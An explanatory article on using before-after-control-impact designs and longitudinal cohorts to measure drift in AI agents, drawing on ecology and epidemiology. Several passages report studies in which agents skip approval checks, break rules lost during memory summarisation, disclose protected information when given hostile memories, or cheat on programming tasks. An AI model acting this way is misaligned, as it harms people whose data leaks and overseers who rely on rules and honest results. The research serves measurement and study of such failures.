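# Before-after-control-impact designs and longitudinal cohorts for measuring drift in AI agents

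## Agent drift and two research traditions that study slow change

Agent drift is a lasting change in how an AI agent tends to behave, beyond the ordinary variation between its answers and any change in the tasks people give it. Drift becomes a concern once an agent works for weeks or months and carries something over from one task to the next. Researchers in two older fields have long had a similar problem. Ecologists developed the before-after-control-impact (BACI) design to find out whether, for example, a power station has harmed the fish near its outfall, when fish numbers rise and fall anyway. They measure an affected site and an unaffected one, both before and after the station starts up. Epidemiologists use longitudinal cohorts, following the same people for years, to find out what smoking does to them over decades. In November 2026 two public health researchers published a cohort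 study whose members are AI agents.

### What an agent is and what its memory holds

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites both OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". For measuring drift, it is enough to define an agent as a language model run in a loop with tools, and often a memory, to carry out tasks. On each pass, the model receives text and produces text, which may include a request to use a tool such as a calendar or a mail program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next pass.

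A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. They don't change in everyday use. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, points out that the provider's service also keeps nothing between calls, so the same instructions with an empty memory give the model exactly the same input as on day one. Anything the agent carries over must therefore be stored outside the model, and that store is the agent's memory.

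Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort memories by purpose. Factual memory holds what the agent has picked up about its users and surroundings, a client's address for instance. Experiential memory holds lessons from earlier tasks. Working memory is scratch space for the task in hand. The store also has a life of its own: the system forms new entries out of selected pieces of what happened, later merges or deletes some of them, and retrieves the ones that look relevant when a task comes in. In slightly simplified notation, Hu and colleagues write one step of an agent as

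$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $Q$ is the task and $m_t$ is the material retrieved from memory. The function $\pi$ stands for the model and its fixed set-up. Hold $\pi$, $o_t$ and $Q$ constant, and the action can still change, because $m_t$ can. (Some systems write experience into the weights themselves, and then $\pi$ changes as well. The memories in the experiments below are text.)

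### How stored text changes behaviour

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses 105 scenarios, each pairing a professional task with unrelated personal memories. For example, a person's habit of skimming novels should not affect how thoroughly an agent checks a product catalogue before a large merge. The agents did every task with no memory, with neutral memories and with memories that all leaned one way, such as towards speed or thrift. The study measured the share of important settings that changed to a worse value than the agent chose with no memory. Slanted memories raised this share in all eight models, from between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories to between 0.38 and 0.83.

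Those numbers are worst cases because the researchers refined each scenario over several rounds to make the effect as large as possible. The results therefore don't show how often it would occur in an ordinary office. Some of the effect also came from shared wording between memory and task. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios to remove the overlap, 85% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excess errors remained, as did 41% of GPT-5.4's, so the memories' content may still explain much of the effect. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a related result for open-ended advice, where stored details about a user shifted the model's written reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations.

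In both studies, though, the researchers supplied the memories rather than following an agent as it built up its own over months of work. A memory store built up that way may itself change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can remove nuance, so that the recorded strength of a preference shifts slightly with each rewrite. *Agent Drift* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which an agent's outputs later return as its inputs, and one needlessly wordy answer becomes a precedent for the next. The paper's figures come from simulation, so the loop is best treated as a hypothesis about real agents.

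### An assistant that breaks a rule more often

In an invented example, an AI office assistant must check with an employee before it sends any document outside the firm. It skipped the check on 6 of 200 requests to send documents out in month one and on 14 of 200 in month three, so its breach rate rose from 3% to 7%. The manager suspects that something in the assistant's memory caused the increase.

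The change may be due to chance. Models usually generate text with a random element, so an agent given the same request can check on one occasion and not on the next. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) compared pairs of agents built on the same model and working on the same task. In 19% of pairs, one agent got the answer right and the other got it wrong. If each of the assistant's 20 breaches was equally likely to fall in either month, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, so this split is weak grounds for dismissing the assistant.

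The work may have changed instead. Suppose that every month the assistant skips the check on 2% of routine requests and 12% of urgent ones. In month one, it received 180 routine requests and 20 urgent ones, which gives about 6 breaches. In month three, at the end of the quarter, it received 100 of each, which gives about 14. The increase comes entirely from the larger share of urgent requests.

The measurement could also have changed. Suppose the assistant skipped the check 14 times in each month, but the person reading the logs in month one noticed only 6 of them, and a more careful colleague took over in month three. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found a similar problem in 2,611 recordings of a deployed agent that conducts job interviews. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing reviewer. The resulting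 error was the opposite of the manager's, because the average score looked flat from March to August while scores adjusted for who did the reviewing rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. Software roles also grew from 17% to 27% of the interviews between March and May, but Zhang and Esposito could not establish how much that mattered because the recordings included no information about the job.

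If the manager can rule all of that out and the assistant's tendency really has changed for good, then it has drifted by the definition above. Its memory could be the cause, perhaps because it stored a note that a busy partner dislikes interruptions. But someone may have edited its instructions in month two, or the provider may have altered the model. Zhang and Esposito note that a provider can change a model while keeping its name. In either of those cases, a new assistant with an empty memory would break the rule just as often, and clearing the old one's memory would fix nothing. The manager therefore has to determine both whether the agent drifted and whether its experience caused the drift, and the second question is usually harder.

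### Exposure, probes, occasions and snapshots

The exposure is the experience whose effect the study measures. For the assistant, it is three months of accumulated memory. An exposed agent receives the exposure, and a control agent is a comparable agent that does not.

Researchers use probes, which are fixed test questions or small tasks that each measure one tendency, so that changes in workload don't affect the comparison. A probe for the assistant could be a mock request to send a price list to a client, identical each time. An occasion is a point in the study when researchers give the probes to all the agents. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, shows why the timing of occasions matters. It used five probes in five wordings each, at eight points up to step 1,500 of a session, and recorded the gap between the real session and a comparison session of filler text.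 A gap of 0.30 counted as drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 at steps 1 and 5 but 0.68 by step 25, so a study that stopped at step 5 would have missed the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 at step 1, which is hard to attribute to accumulated experience. Claude Opus 4.1 never reached the threshold. These measurements were all made within single sessions, so they don't show whether such a shift lasts beyond the session.

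A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's full state, including its model, instructions and memory, that researchers can run again. Leaving out one of these parts can spoil a comparison. In one run, *Layered Mutability* restored an agent's original description of itself but kept 50 memory items from when that description was different. The agent's answers stayed nearly as far from their starting point as they had been before the restoration. The memory items may have preserved the changed behaviour, or the distance measure may only have picked up the topics in them; the paper treats both as possible. For a hosted model, which researchers can reach only through a provider's service, a snapshot can record the model's name but not its weights, and the provider may run a different model under the same name.

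### Watching an unaffected site

The San Onofre nuclear power station in California discharges its cooling water into the sea near a forest of giant kelp. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the discharge created a muddy plume that cut the light in the kelp forest by an average of 16%. Fish counts from before and after start-up would be weak evidence of the station's effect because, as Schwarz (2025) explains in *Design and Analysis of BACI Studies*, rainfall may differ between the periods and measuring devices may improve. Kastendiek and Parker (1989), in *Kelp Bed Fish*, therefore also used counts from a second kelp forest, 5 to 6 km up the coast from the station. Divers surveyed both forests in the autumns of 1980 and 1981, before two new reactors were in operation, and again in 1985 and 1986. In the forest near the station, the number of fish living near the bottom had fallen by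 70% relative to the distant forest, a loss of about 191,000 fish.

Conner, Saunders and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating impacts using a BACI design, ratios, and a Bayesian approach*, trace the design to the ecologists Eberhardt and Green, and say that the need to assess a nuclear power plant was a main reason for its development. Green (1978), in *Optimal Impact Study Design and Analysis*, required that the impact has not yet happened, that its type, time and place are known, that both the organisms and their environment are measured, and that a similar area beyond the reach of the impact serves as a control. Green (1979) included the approach in a general handbook, *Sampling design and statistical methods for environmental biologists*, the following year. Green's version needed only one visit to the sites before the impact and one after. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert objected in 1984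 that the difference between any two stretches of river changes all the time, with or without a polluter.

Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, conceded that single visits could not work and proposed sampling both sites at the same times, many times before the discharge begins and many times after. They distinguished the number of animals at a site on a given day from the average level around which that number varies. The impact question concerns the average, but one visit gives only a single day's count. An agent's tendency to break a rule differs in much the same way from what it did on one particular afternoon. Such a study produces the BACI contrast, the change at the affected site minus the change at the control site.

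### Following the same people for years

Researchers could not assign women to smoke for a decade, and smokers do not all start at the same time, so the Nurses' Health Study recorded what its members were already doing. It began in 1976, when 121,700 nurses in 11 American states completed a mailed questionnaire. A new questionnaire has followed every two years, with response rates above 90% according to *Exposure to Traffic Pollution and Increased Risk of Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a later paper that draws on the same women. Jiang and Colditz use the study's analysis of smoking and stroke as their model. *Cigarette Smoking and Risk of Stroke in Middle-Aged Women* (Colditz, Bonita and colleagues, 1988) followed 118,539 women over eight years, for a total of 908,447 person-years (one person-year is one woman followed for one year). It included only women free of heart disease, stroke and cancer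 at the start, so that the record of smoking came before the illness. It found 274 strokes, or about 30 per 100,000 person-years. Compared with women of the same age who had never smoked, those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day had 2.2 times the risk of stroke, and those who smoked 25 or more had 3.7 times the risk.

The comparison is with women of the same age because strokes become more common with age, whether or not a woman smokes. Age is one of three measures of time in a long cohort study. The second is calendar time, since a new treatment reaches everyone in the same year, and the third is generation, since women born in 1921 and in 1946 grew up with different habits. Agents have counterparts to all three. An agent's age is its tenure, counted in tasks completed or in time since its first task. A period effect is a change that reaches all agents on the same date, such as a provider's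 update. A cohort of agents is a group that started together or from the same model version.

The table matches field researchers' terms with those for agents. A sampling square, or quadrat, is a small plot in which an ecologist counts every animal. Jiang and Colditz make one comparison differently, likening the underlying model to a person's genes.

| In the field | With agents | For the office assistant |
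|---|---|---|
| Site | Agent | One assistant with its own memory |
| Unaffected site | Control agent | A second assistant whose memory stays empty |
| Survey date | Occasion | The last Friday of each month |
| Sampling square | Probe | A mock request to send a price list to a client |
| Discharge | Exposure | Months of accumulated memory |
| Birth year | Starting version | The model release the assistant began on |

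## The before-after-control-impact contrast and what simpler comparisons get wrong

Many studies lack either control units or measurements from before the impact, and some lack both. This matters because estimated drift can vary widely depending on which measurements the researcher has, even when the agents and probes are the same.

### Four estimates from the same agents

In an invented example, a firm's purchasing agents must ask for approval before they spend more than $500. For the first three months, every agent starts each task with an empty memory. From month four, half of them, the exposed agents, keep their memories from one task to the next. The other half, the control agents, still start each task with an empty memory. Each month, researchers give all the agents the same probes, which are mock purchases above the limit. The exposed agents ask for approval on 92% of probes in the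 first three months and 81% in the next three. The control agents' rate falls from 90% to 85%.

In an after-only design, the researcher has no control agents and measures the exposed agents only from month four. An average score of 81% doesn't show whether they changed. *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses* (Christie, Amano and colleagues, 2019) therefore subtracts the first measurement after the impact from the last. The exposed agents scored 85% in month four and 82% in month six, so the estimate is −3 points. This estimate excludes any decline before the month-four probes.

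A before-after design adds the earlier measurements of the exposed agents and gives 81 − 92 = −11 points. But the control agents, which had no memory, also fell, by 5 points, perhaps because the provider updated the model that every agent runs on. The before-after estimate would then include the effect of that update as well as the effect of memory.

A control-impact design compares the two groups after exposure has begun and gives 81 − 85 = −4 points. The provider's update cancels out because it reached both groups. But the exposed agents were 2 points ahead before exposure, perhaps because their department wrote stricter instructions, so the comparison understates their decline.

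The BACI design uses all four averages. Write $E$ for the exposed agents' average and $C$ for the control agents':

$$\text{BACI contrast} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

For the purchasing agents this is (81 − 92) − (85 − 90) = −6 points.

| Design | Calculation | Estimate (points) | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-only | 82 − 85 | −3 | Other changes since month four; any earlier fall is missing |
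| Before-after | 81 − 92 | −11 | Changes that reached all agents |
| Control-impact | 81 − 85 | −4 | Differences between the groups before exposure |
| BACI | (81 − 92) − (85 − 90) | −6 | Changes that reached only one group |

If −6 is the true effect, the before-after estimate equals that effect plus the shared change of −5, and the control-impact estimate equals the effect plus the head start of +2. Neither error has a fixed size or direction. If the exposed agents had started at 98% and fallen by the same 11 points, they would have ended at 87%. The control-impact estimate would then have been +2, and memory would have seemed to make the agents more careful, even though the BACI contrast would still have been −6.

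More probes would not correct the bias in the before-after estimate. *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* (Christie, Abecasis and colleagues, 2020) splits the error of an estimate into design bias, modelling bias and statistical noise. A larger sample reduces only the noise, so a million probes a month would just bring the before-after estimate very close to −11.

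Schwarz works through a survey of shore crabs on two beaches, one near the cooling-water outlet of a power plant and a control beach across the water. A before-after comparison shows that crab density near the outlet fell by about 24% after the plant started. A control-impact comparison shows that density there was then about 27% lower than on the control beach. But density on the control beach had also fallen by about 10%, and density near the outlet was already about 14% lower than on the control beach before the plant started. The before-after-control-impact contrast accounts for both differences and gives a fall of about 15%. The survey had only four to six sampling squares per beach on each visit, and a contrast at least that large would occur by chance about 19% of the time if the plant had no effect. Either simpler comparison would have made the case against the plant look much stronger.

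### A difference on every occasion

The crab survey compared one visit before the plant started with one visit after. In the paired series of Stewart-Oaten and colleagues, which has many visits, researchers subtract the control score from the exposed score on each occasion. They then average the differences from before the exposure. That average is their estimate of the gap that would have continued if nothing had happened. Finally, they average the differences from after the start and subtract the earlier average from the later one. Conner and colleagues give the calculation as

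$$\bar{d}_{\text{after}} - \bar{d}_{\text{before}}$$

where each $d$ is the difference on one occasion. The purchasing agents' monthly scores were:

| Month | Exposed (%) | Control (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 93 | +2 |
| 2 | 88 | 87 | +1 |
| 3 | 93 | 90 | +3 |
| 4 (memory on) | 85 | 88 | −3 |
| 5 | 76 | 81 | −5 |
| 6 | 82 | 86 | −4 |

The differences average +2 before and −4 after, so the contrast is again −6. It has to be, because these are the same twelve numbers in another order. What the pairing adds is a fair measure of how much the gap varies when nothing is going on. Month two was bad for everybody, and the exposed agents' scores ranged over 7 points before they had any memory at all. A fall of 11 points is less impressive against that background. The differences ranged over only 2 points in the same three months, and then all of them dropped below zero.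 (How many occasions a study needs before such a drop is convincing depends on the standard error, which a later section works out.)

Subtracting the control group's results from the exposed group's removes the effect of an outside event only if both groups were measured while it was affecting them. If researchers probe the exposed agents on the 1st and the control agents on the 20th, and the provider changes the model on the 10th, the difference for that month includes the effect of the provider's change.

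In December 2009, a restoration project put artificial beaver dams across Bridge Creek in Oregon to improve the habitat of young steelhead trout. Conner and colleagues estimated the survival of tagged fish there and in a control stream without such dams, Murderers Creek, over eight seasons before and seven after. Two of the eight earlier seasons were winters, compared with three of the seven later ones, and survival in Murderers Creek was consistently lower in winter. Comparing average survival before and after would therefore have attributed the effect of the extra winter to the dams. Conner and colleagues instead divided survival in Bridge Creek by survival in Murderers Creek for each season, then compared the average ratios before and after. Survival in Bridge Creek rose relative to Murderers Creek after the dams went in.

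### The assumption of parallel movement

The contrast of −6 measures the effect of memory only if the exposed agents would otherwise have fallen by the same 5 points as the control agents, from 92% to 87%. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, because the exposed agents received their memories, so there is no record of how they would have scored without them.

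The earlier occasions offer an indirect check on whether the groups move in parallel. If they do, the difference between them should stay roughly constant before exposure. In the table it was +2, +1 and +3, which looks steady enough. If it had been +4, +2 and 0, the average would still be +2 and the contrast still −6, but the exposed agents would have been losing 2 points a month relative to the controls before they had any memory. If that trend had continued, the next three differences would have been −2, −4 and −6. Their average is −4, the same as in the table, so the contrast could have arisen without any effect of memory. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues warn against using the design where local events give the two sites different long-term trends, and add that statistical tests can detect such cases.

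A steady record before the exposure supports the assumption that the gap would have stayed constant, but doesn't prove it. Three differences are very few, and +2, +1 and +3 would also fit a gap that was widening by half a point a month. In that case, the exposed agents should have been about 3.5 points ahead by month five, and the effect of memory would be nearer −7.5 than −6. The record also stops when the exposure starts. If a manager loosened the exposed agents' instructions in month four, the earlier differences wouldn't show it, and the estimated effect of memory would include the effect of that edit. Only a good choice of control agents protects against this. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign copies of the same agent to the two groups.

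Parallel movement is not the only assumption a researcher can make with these data. The main alternative is covariance adjustment, which subtracts only part of the earlier gap:

$$(E_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}) - b\,(E_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

The number $b$ comes from the data and reflects how well a unit's earlier score predicts its later one. Setting $b = 1$ gives the BACI contrast, and $b = 0$ gives the control-impact estimate. If $b$ were 0.5, the purchasing agents' estimate would be −5. Subtracting only part of the head start makes sense when it was partly luck, because luck doesn't carry over into the next period. But this approach assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both which units receive the exposure and how they score.

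The choice between the two analyses can change the result. In the non-randomised datasets that Christie and colleagues examined in 2020, the two gave estimates of opposite sign for 27% of the measured responses, although none of these pairs had both estimates clearly different from zero. Choosing one analysis before seeing the results is safer.

### Percentages or log-odds

Whether two groups move in parallel also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose another group of exposed agents drops from keeping the rule on 95% of probes to 86%, while their controls drop from 50% to 40%. In percentage points, the exposed agents lost 9 and the controls lost 10, so the contrast is +1 and memory seems harmless or even slightly helpful.

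Now take the odds, which are the number of times an agent keeps the rule for each time it breaks it. The exposed agents' odds fell from 19 to about 6, a loss of two thirds. The controls' odds fell from 1 to about 0.67, a loss of one third. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds:

$$\left(\ln\frac{0.86}{0.14} - \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right) - \left(\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50}\right) = -1.13 + 0.41 \approx -0.72$$

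On this scale memory did harm, since it roughly halved the exposed agents' odds of keeping the rule relative to the controls. Both answers are arithmetically correct, but they assume different things about what would have happened without memory. If a bad spell lowers every agent's score by the same number of points, the exposed agents should have dropped to 85%, so 86% is slightly better than expected. If it cuts every agent's odds by the same proportion, they should have dropped only to about 93%, so 86% is much worse.

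Ecologists usually prefer logarithms. Schwarz recommends them for nearly all BACI analyses because the result doesn't depend on the unit and is easy to read as a percentage change. In one of his examples, the average weight of fish in a reservoir rises from 2.0 to 2.1 kg after a factory opens, while in a control lake it rises from 1.8 to 2.0 kg. The raw contrast is −0.1 in kilograms and −100 in grams. In logarithms it is about −0.06 with either unit, because the average weight rose 5% in the reservoir and 11% in the control lake. Schwarz makes an exception for temperature, which has no natural zero, so 10°C is not twice as hot as 5°C.

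That reasoning carries over well to agent measurements with a true zero and no ceiling, such as dollars spent or tool calls per task. It works less well for the share of probes on which an agent keeps a rule. A percentage has no unit to worry about, and its plain logarithm gives different answers depending on whether the researcher counts successes or failures:

| Scale | Exposed change | Control change | Contrast | Apparent effect of memory |
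|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points kept | −9 | −10 | +1 | Slightly helpful |
| Log of share kept | −0.10 | −0.22 | +0.12 | Helpful |
| Log of share broken | +1.03 | +0.18 | +0.85 | Harmful |
| Log-odds of keeping | −1.13 | −0.41 | −0.72 | Harmful |

Log-odds avoid this problem because counting failures instead of successes only reverses the sign and leaves the conclusion unchanged. Very reliable agents can score 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. The usual remedy is to fit a statistical model to the raw counts of kept and broken probes.

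The right scale depends partly on the study's purpose. If the firm wants to know how many unauthorised purchases memory will add, and each costs about the same, percentage points measure this directly. If the firm wants to know whether memory changed the agents' tendency, the better scale is the one on which shared disturbances move both groups equally. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues call this property additivity, treat it as a central assumption of the design, and discuss transforming the data to achieve it. Measurements from before exposure can also help in choosing the scale. If a bad month took the controls from 50% to 40% and the agents later exposed only from 95% to 93%, the groups moved by 10 and 2 points but by similar amounts in log-odds (−0.41 and −0.36), which would favour log-odds.

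Researchers should make this choice using only the earlier occasions and write it down before the exposure starts. Someone who has already seen both +1 and −0.72 can pick the more convenient one. It also helps to report the contrast on the other scale, so that readers can see whether the conclusion holds. It often will if the groups begin at similar levels. The purchasing agents started at 92% and 90%, and their contrast is negative on both scales, at −6 points and −0.53 in log-odds.

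### How much bias each design leaves

The invented cases show that simpler designs can go wrong, but not how often or how badly. Christie and colleagues tried to measure this in 2019 by simulating animal populations, basing the sizes of changes over time and differences between sites on 47 real ecological datasets. They used each design to estimate the effect of an impact that caused a sudden, lasting change, and counted how often the estimate had the right sign and came within 30% of the true effect.

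With one site of each kind, BACI managed this in 61% of runs, before-after in 21%, control-impact in 16% and after-only in 9%. Across all the sample sizes tested, BACI was 2.9 to 4.1 times as accurate as before-after and 3.8 to 5.6 times as accurate as control-impact. (These figures are from the April 2019 preprint, which the team later revised for publication.) Going from one site of each kind to fifty raised BACI's success rate by 29 percentage points, but raised the before-after rate by only 0.8 points and the control-impact rate by only 0.2, as one would expect if the errors of those two designs are mostly bias. The simpler designs often got even the direction of the effect wrong. Before-after got it right 68% of the time, control-impact 72%, and after-only no more often than chance, compared with at least 93% for BACI.

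BACI was also 1.1 to 1.5 times as accurate as a randomised trial, which assigns sites to the two groups at random and compares them afterwards. This is surprising, because random assignment removes systematic differences between groups. But Christie and colleagues defined the true effect as the change at the impact sites minus the change at the control sites, which is the quantity BACI estimates. In the simulation, the two groups' densities differed by chance before the impact, even in the randomised trials. The definition subtracts that difference, whereas a randomised trial that measures only afterwards cannot. Since the difference had no influence on the densities after the impact, ignoring it was not a real mistake, and BACI's apparent advantage over randomised trials should carry little weight.

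The same definition limits what the simulation can show about BACI. It assumes that, without the impact, the impact sites would have changed as much as the control sites did, so parallel movement is built into the simulation. The results are good evidence of how badly the simpler designs do under that condition, but they don't show how often real sites meet it.

Real data are more informative on that point. In the 2020 study, Christie and colleagues collected 49 environmental datasets with full before-after-control-impact measurements, some of them from randomised experiments. They then discarded parts of each dataset to imitate the simpler designs. Dropping the control sites leaves a before-after study, and dropping the earlier measurements leaves a control-impact study. About 1,000 such comparisons went into a statistical model that estimated how widely each design's bias varied from one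 dataset to another. A larger number means a more biased design:

| Design | Randomised datasets | Non-randomised datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BACI, full subtraction | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| BACI, covariance adjustment | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Control-impact | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| Before-after | 0.773 | 0.645 |

Randomised designs did best, at 0.005, when the researchers compared the groups afterwards or used covariance adjustment. Full subtraction did slightly worse in randomised data, probably because removing a chance gap between the groups adds noise. Before-after designs were by far the worst. Their bias varied about as much as the true effects (0.70 to 0.75 on the same scale), so a before-after estimate could easily be mostly bias.

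The ranking of BACI above control-impact in non-randomised data is less secure, because their plausible ranges overlap. The range is 0.004 to 0.049 for BACI with full subtraction and 0.008 to 0.137 for control-impact. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes each design's bias averages out to zero, which they could not verify for the non-randomised data. They also did not gather the datasets through a systematic search. Ecologists may have chosen BACI for sites where they expected problems, which would make the simpler designs look worse than they usually are. None of this seems likely to change the before-after design's poor ranking, given the size of the gap.

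A recent review of river experiments appears to support BACI even more strongly. *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* (Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,284 effect sizes from 53 experiments that reduced water flow. BACI experiments found effects about 2.1 times as large as before-after experiments and 1.7 times as large as control-impact experiments. Haristoy and colleagues conclude that weak designs have led ecologists to underestimate the harm drought does.

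That may be right, but a larger estimate is not necessarily more accurate. The review compares different experiments, whereas the 2020 study compared designs within the same data. The BACI experiments were also much larger, with a median effective sample size of about 41, against 2 for before-after experiments. The figure of 2.1 depends heavily on a statistical correction for this difference. Without the correction, the reported averages imply a ratio of about 1.4. Haristoy and colleagues also ignored the sign of each effect, so a random error in either direction counts as an impact.

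Perhaps the most telling result is that, in the before-after experiments, larger cuts in flow went with smaller effects, which is hard to believe of real droughts. The BACI experiments tended to show the opposite. Simple designs do not always underestimate effects, however. Among the purchasing agents, the before-after comparison nearly doubled the estimated effect, while the control-impact comparison reduced it by a third.

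### Two agent studies by design

*Agent Drift* uses a before-after design, and its figures are projections from simulation. In each of 847 simulated workflows, it takes the first 20 interactions as a baseline and compares later behaviour with it on a 12-component stability score. It has no control group of agents without accumulated experience. In a live system, this kind of score would fall after a provider's update just as it would after real drift.

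The paper's most striking figure, a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, comes from a different comparison, between workflows whose stability score fell below 0.70 and workflows that stayed above 0.85. This resembles a control-impact design, but it groups workflows by outcome instead of exposure, which makes the comparison partly circular. The score's 12 components include the rate of human intervention, so the increase in interventions that the paper lists as a consequence of drift is to some extent true by definition.

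Its test of remedies does have a BACI layout. Over 200 interactions, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 in workflows without a remedy and from 0.93 to 0.86 in workflows that kept reminding the agents of examples from their early work. The contrast is (0.86 − 0.93) − (0.67 − 0.94) = +0.20. But both groups accumulated experience, so the exposure is the remedy. Even with real agents, the contrast would measure how well reminders work, not how much drift experience causes.

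*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) ran real models in simulated office jobs and varied the agents' supervisors, colleagues and memories. Its memory comparison is a control-impact contrast. In one condition, the agent's preloaded memory recorded past outcomes that favoured caution and proper procedure. In the other, it contained resentment, conspiracy stories or precedents for acting first and asking later. Supervisors and colleagues were neutral in both conditions. During the run, a component that summarised events for the agent's memory added cues that matched the slant of the preloaded memory.

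The outcome was unauthorised disclosure, which counted only if protected information reached someone who had no right to it or became available to them. Reading the information, or trying and failing to send it, did not count. A judge built on another language model classified each run from its record. Across 1,047 pairs of runs matched by model and task, the disclosure rate was 3.5% with the cautious memories and 40.3% with the hostile ones. The rate was higher with hostile memories in all six models, though the gap was much smaller in Tencent's HY-3 (about 3% against 19%) than in most of the others.

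Luo and colleagues took no measurement before the memories were added. That would be a serious weakness in a river study, but it matters much less here because both sides of each pair used the same model, task and files, so there was no earlier difference for a before measurement to remove. They ran each combination only once, and a hosted model's output can vary from run to run, but this variation is very unlikely to produce a gap of 37 points over so many pairs.

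The 37-point gap is between agents given cautious memories and agents given hostile ones, so neither group had an empty memory. With a neutral memory of mixed past outcomes, the average disclosure rate was 16.5%, so about a third of the gap came from cautious memories lowering the rate and about two thirds from hostile memories raising it. A firm that wants to know how memory affects its agents also needs a comparison with agents that have no memory, which *Workerville* does not include. Luo and colleagues also wrote the slant into the memories and gave each agent only five steps of work. Their result is strong evidence that the content of a memory can change how an agent handles confidential information, but it does not show whether months of ordinary work would produce comparable memories, or how quickly the agent's behaviour would change if they did.

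## Setting the start and the dose of exposure when drift is gradual

The purchasing agents had a clean "before" period because, for three months, they started every task with an empty memory. Few deployed agents have a period before exposure to measure, because they start accumulating experience with their first task. Their drift may also have no particular start date, unlike a power station's discharge of water, which begins on a known day.

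Schwarz warns that a BACI analysis assumes a stable average before and after the impact, with a quick jump between the two. He rates the design as good for detecting large, permanent changes, but poor for detecting small or gradual ones and for long-term monitoring. Drift from an agent's growing memory could easily be small, gradual and long-term.

Suppose an agent asks for approval on 92% of probes at its first task, and the rate falls evenly to 82% by task 1,000, while the control agents don't change. A researcher who treats the first 500 tasks as "before" compares an average of 89.5% with one of 84.5% and reports a fall of 5 points. Moving the dividing line to task 200 gives 91% and 86%, also a fall of 5 points. Even a baseline measured before the drift began, at a steady 92%, gives the same result, because the average over the next 1,000 tasks is 87%. The researcher couldn't tell from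 this estimate that the agent is losing a point every 100 tasks or has already lost 10, because a sudden, permanent fall of 5 points would give the same figure. The estimate also depends on when the study stops, since another 1,000 tasks at the same pace would double it.

Statistical methods can search a record for the most likely date of a change, but Wauchope, Amano and colleagues caution in *Evaluating Impact Using Time-Series Data* (2021) that the date can still be hard to establish. In this example, there is no such date because the drift is gradual.

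### Creating an onset

Researchers can create the missing onset, as in the purchasing example, by clearing an agent's memory after every task during a baseline period and then letting memory accumulate. If the agent carries over nothing else between tasks, any trend during the baseline must come from something other than its experience. Researchers can't reset a river this way, so its "before" period still reflects its earlier history.

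For the baseline, somebody has to put up with a forgetful agent for several weeks or pay for test work that nobody needs. Clearing the agent's memory also leaves other traces in place. An agent that saved notes in a shared folder in week one can read them in week three, so the researchers have to reset its files as well.

This remedy comes too late for an agent that has been working for a year, but researchers can still remove its experience. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Designs* (2013) describes a removed-treatment design, in which ecologists measure a site before, during and after a treatment. In a repeated-treatment design, they then apply the treatment again. With an agent, researchers would save a snapshot, clear the memory, run the probes, restore the memory and run the probes again. If memory caused the breaches, they should stop when it is cleared and return when it is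 restored. Ecologists may have to wait for a site to settle between treatments, if it ever does, whereas an agent with a text memory changes back at once. The test shows whether the memory affects the agent now, but not how that effect grew.

When researchers start an exposure by no longer clearing an agent's memory, they know the date it began. The effect is still gradual, because the memory is almost empty on that day.

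### Using events that have dates

Some events in an agent's work have a more definite date. One is compaction, in which software replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary because the record has grown too long for the model to read at once. Another is the arrival of a new tool or user.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect of a single summarisation on seven models. Each session contained a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, then a stretch of routine work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it could see the full record. After one summarisation, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. When they were never given a rule, they did what it would have forbidden in 47%. Three judging models checked 81 of the summarised sessions. The models broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions whose summary kept it, and in 40% of the 63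 whose summary did not.

Omitting the rule from the summary caused the violations, not the longer record, at least in GLM-5.1, the only model on which Chen tested this. The model followed the rule throughout a long unsummarised record, broke it 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and followed it again once Chen put it back into the same summary. A dated event is unlikely to produce a much clearer step, but the step's size depends heavily on the settings. Across the models tested, violations fell from 28% to 7% when Chen allowed summaries of 300 words instead of 15.

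Longer jobs involve many summarisations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary drew on an earlier one that had already lost some rules. A researcher who measured only occasionally could mistake these small steps for smooth drift.

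The dates also ruled out losing the rules during summarisation as the reason some agents began to cheat, because Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first summarisation. They suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate them.

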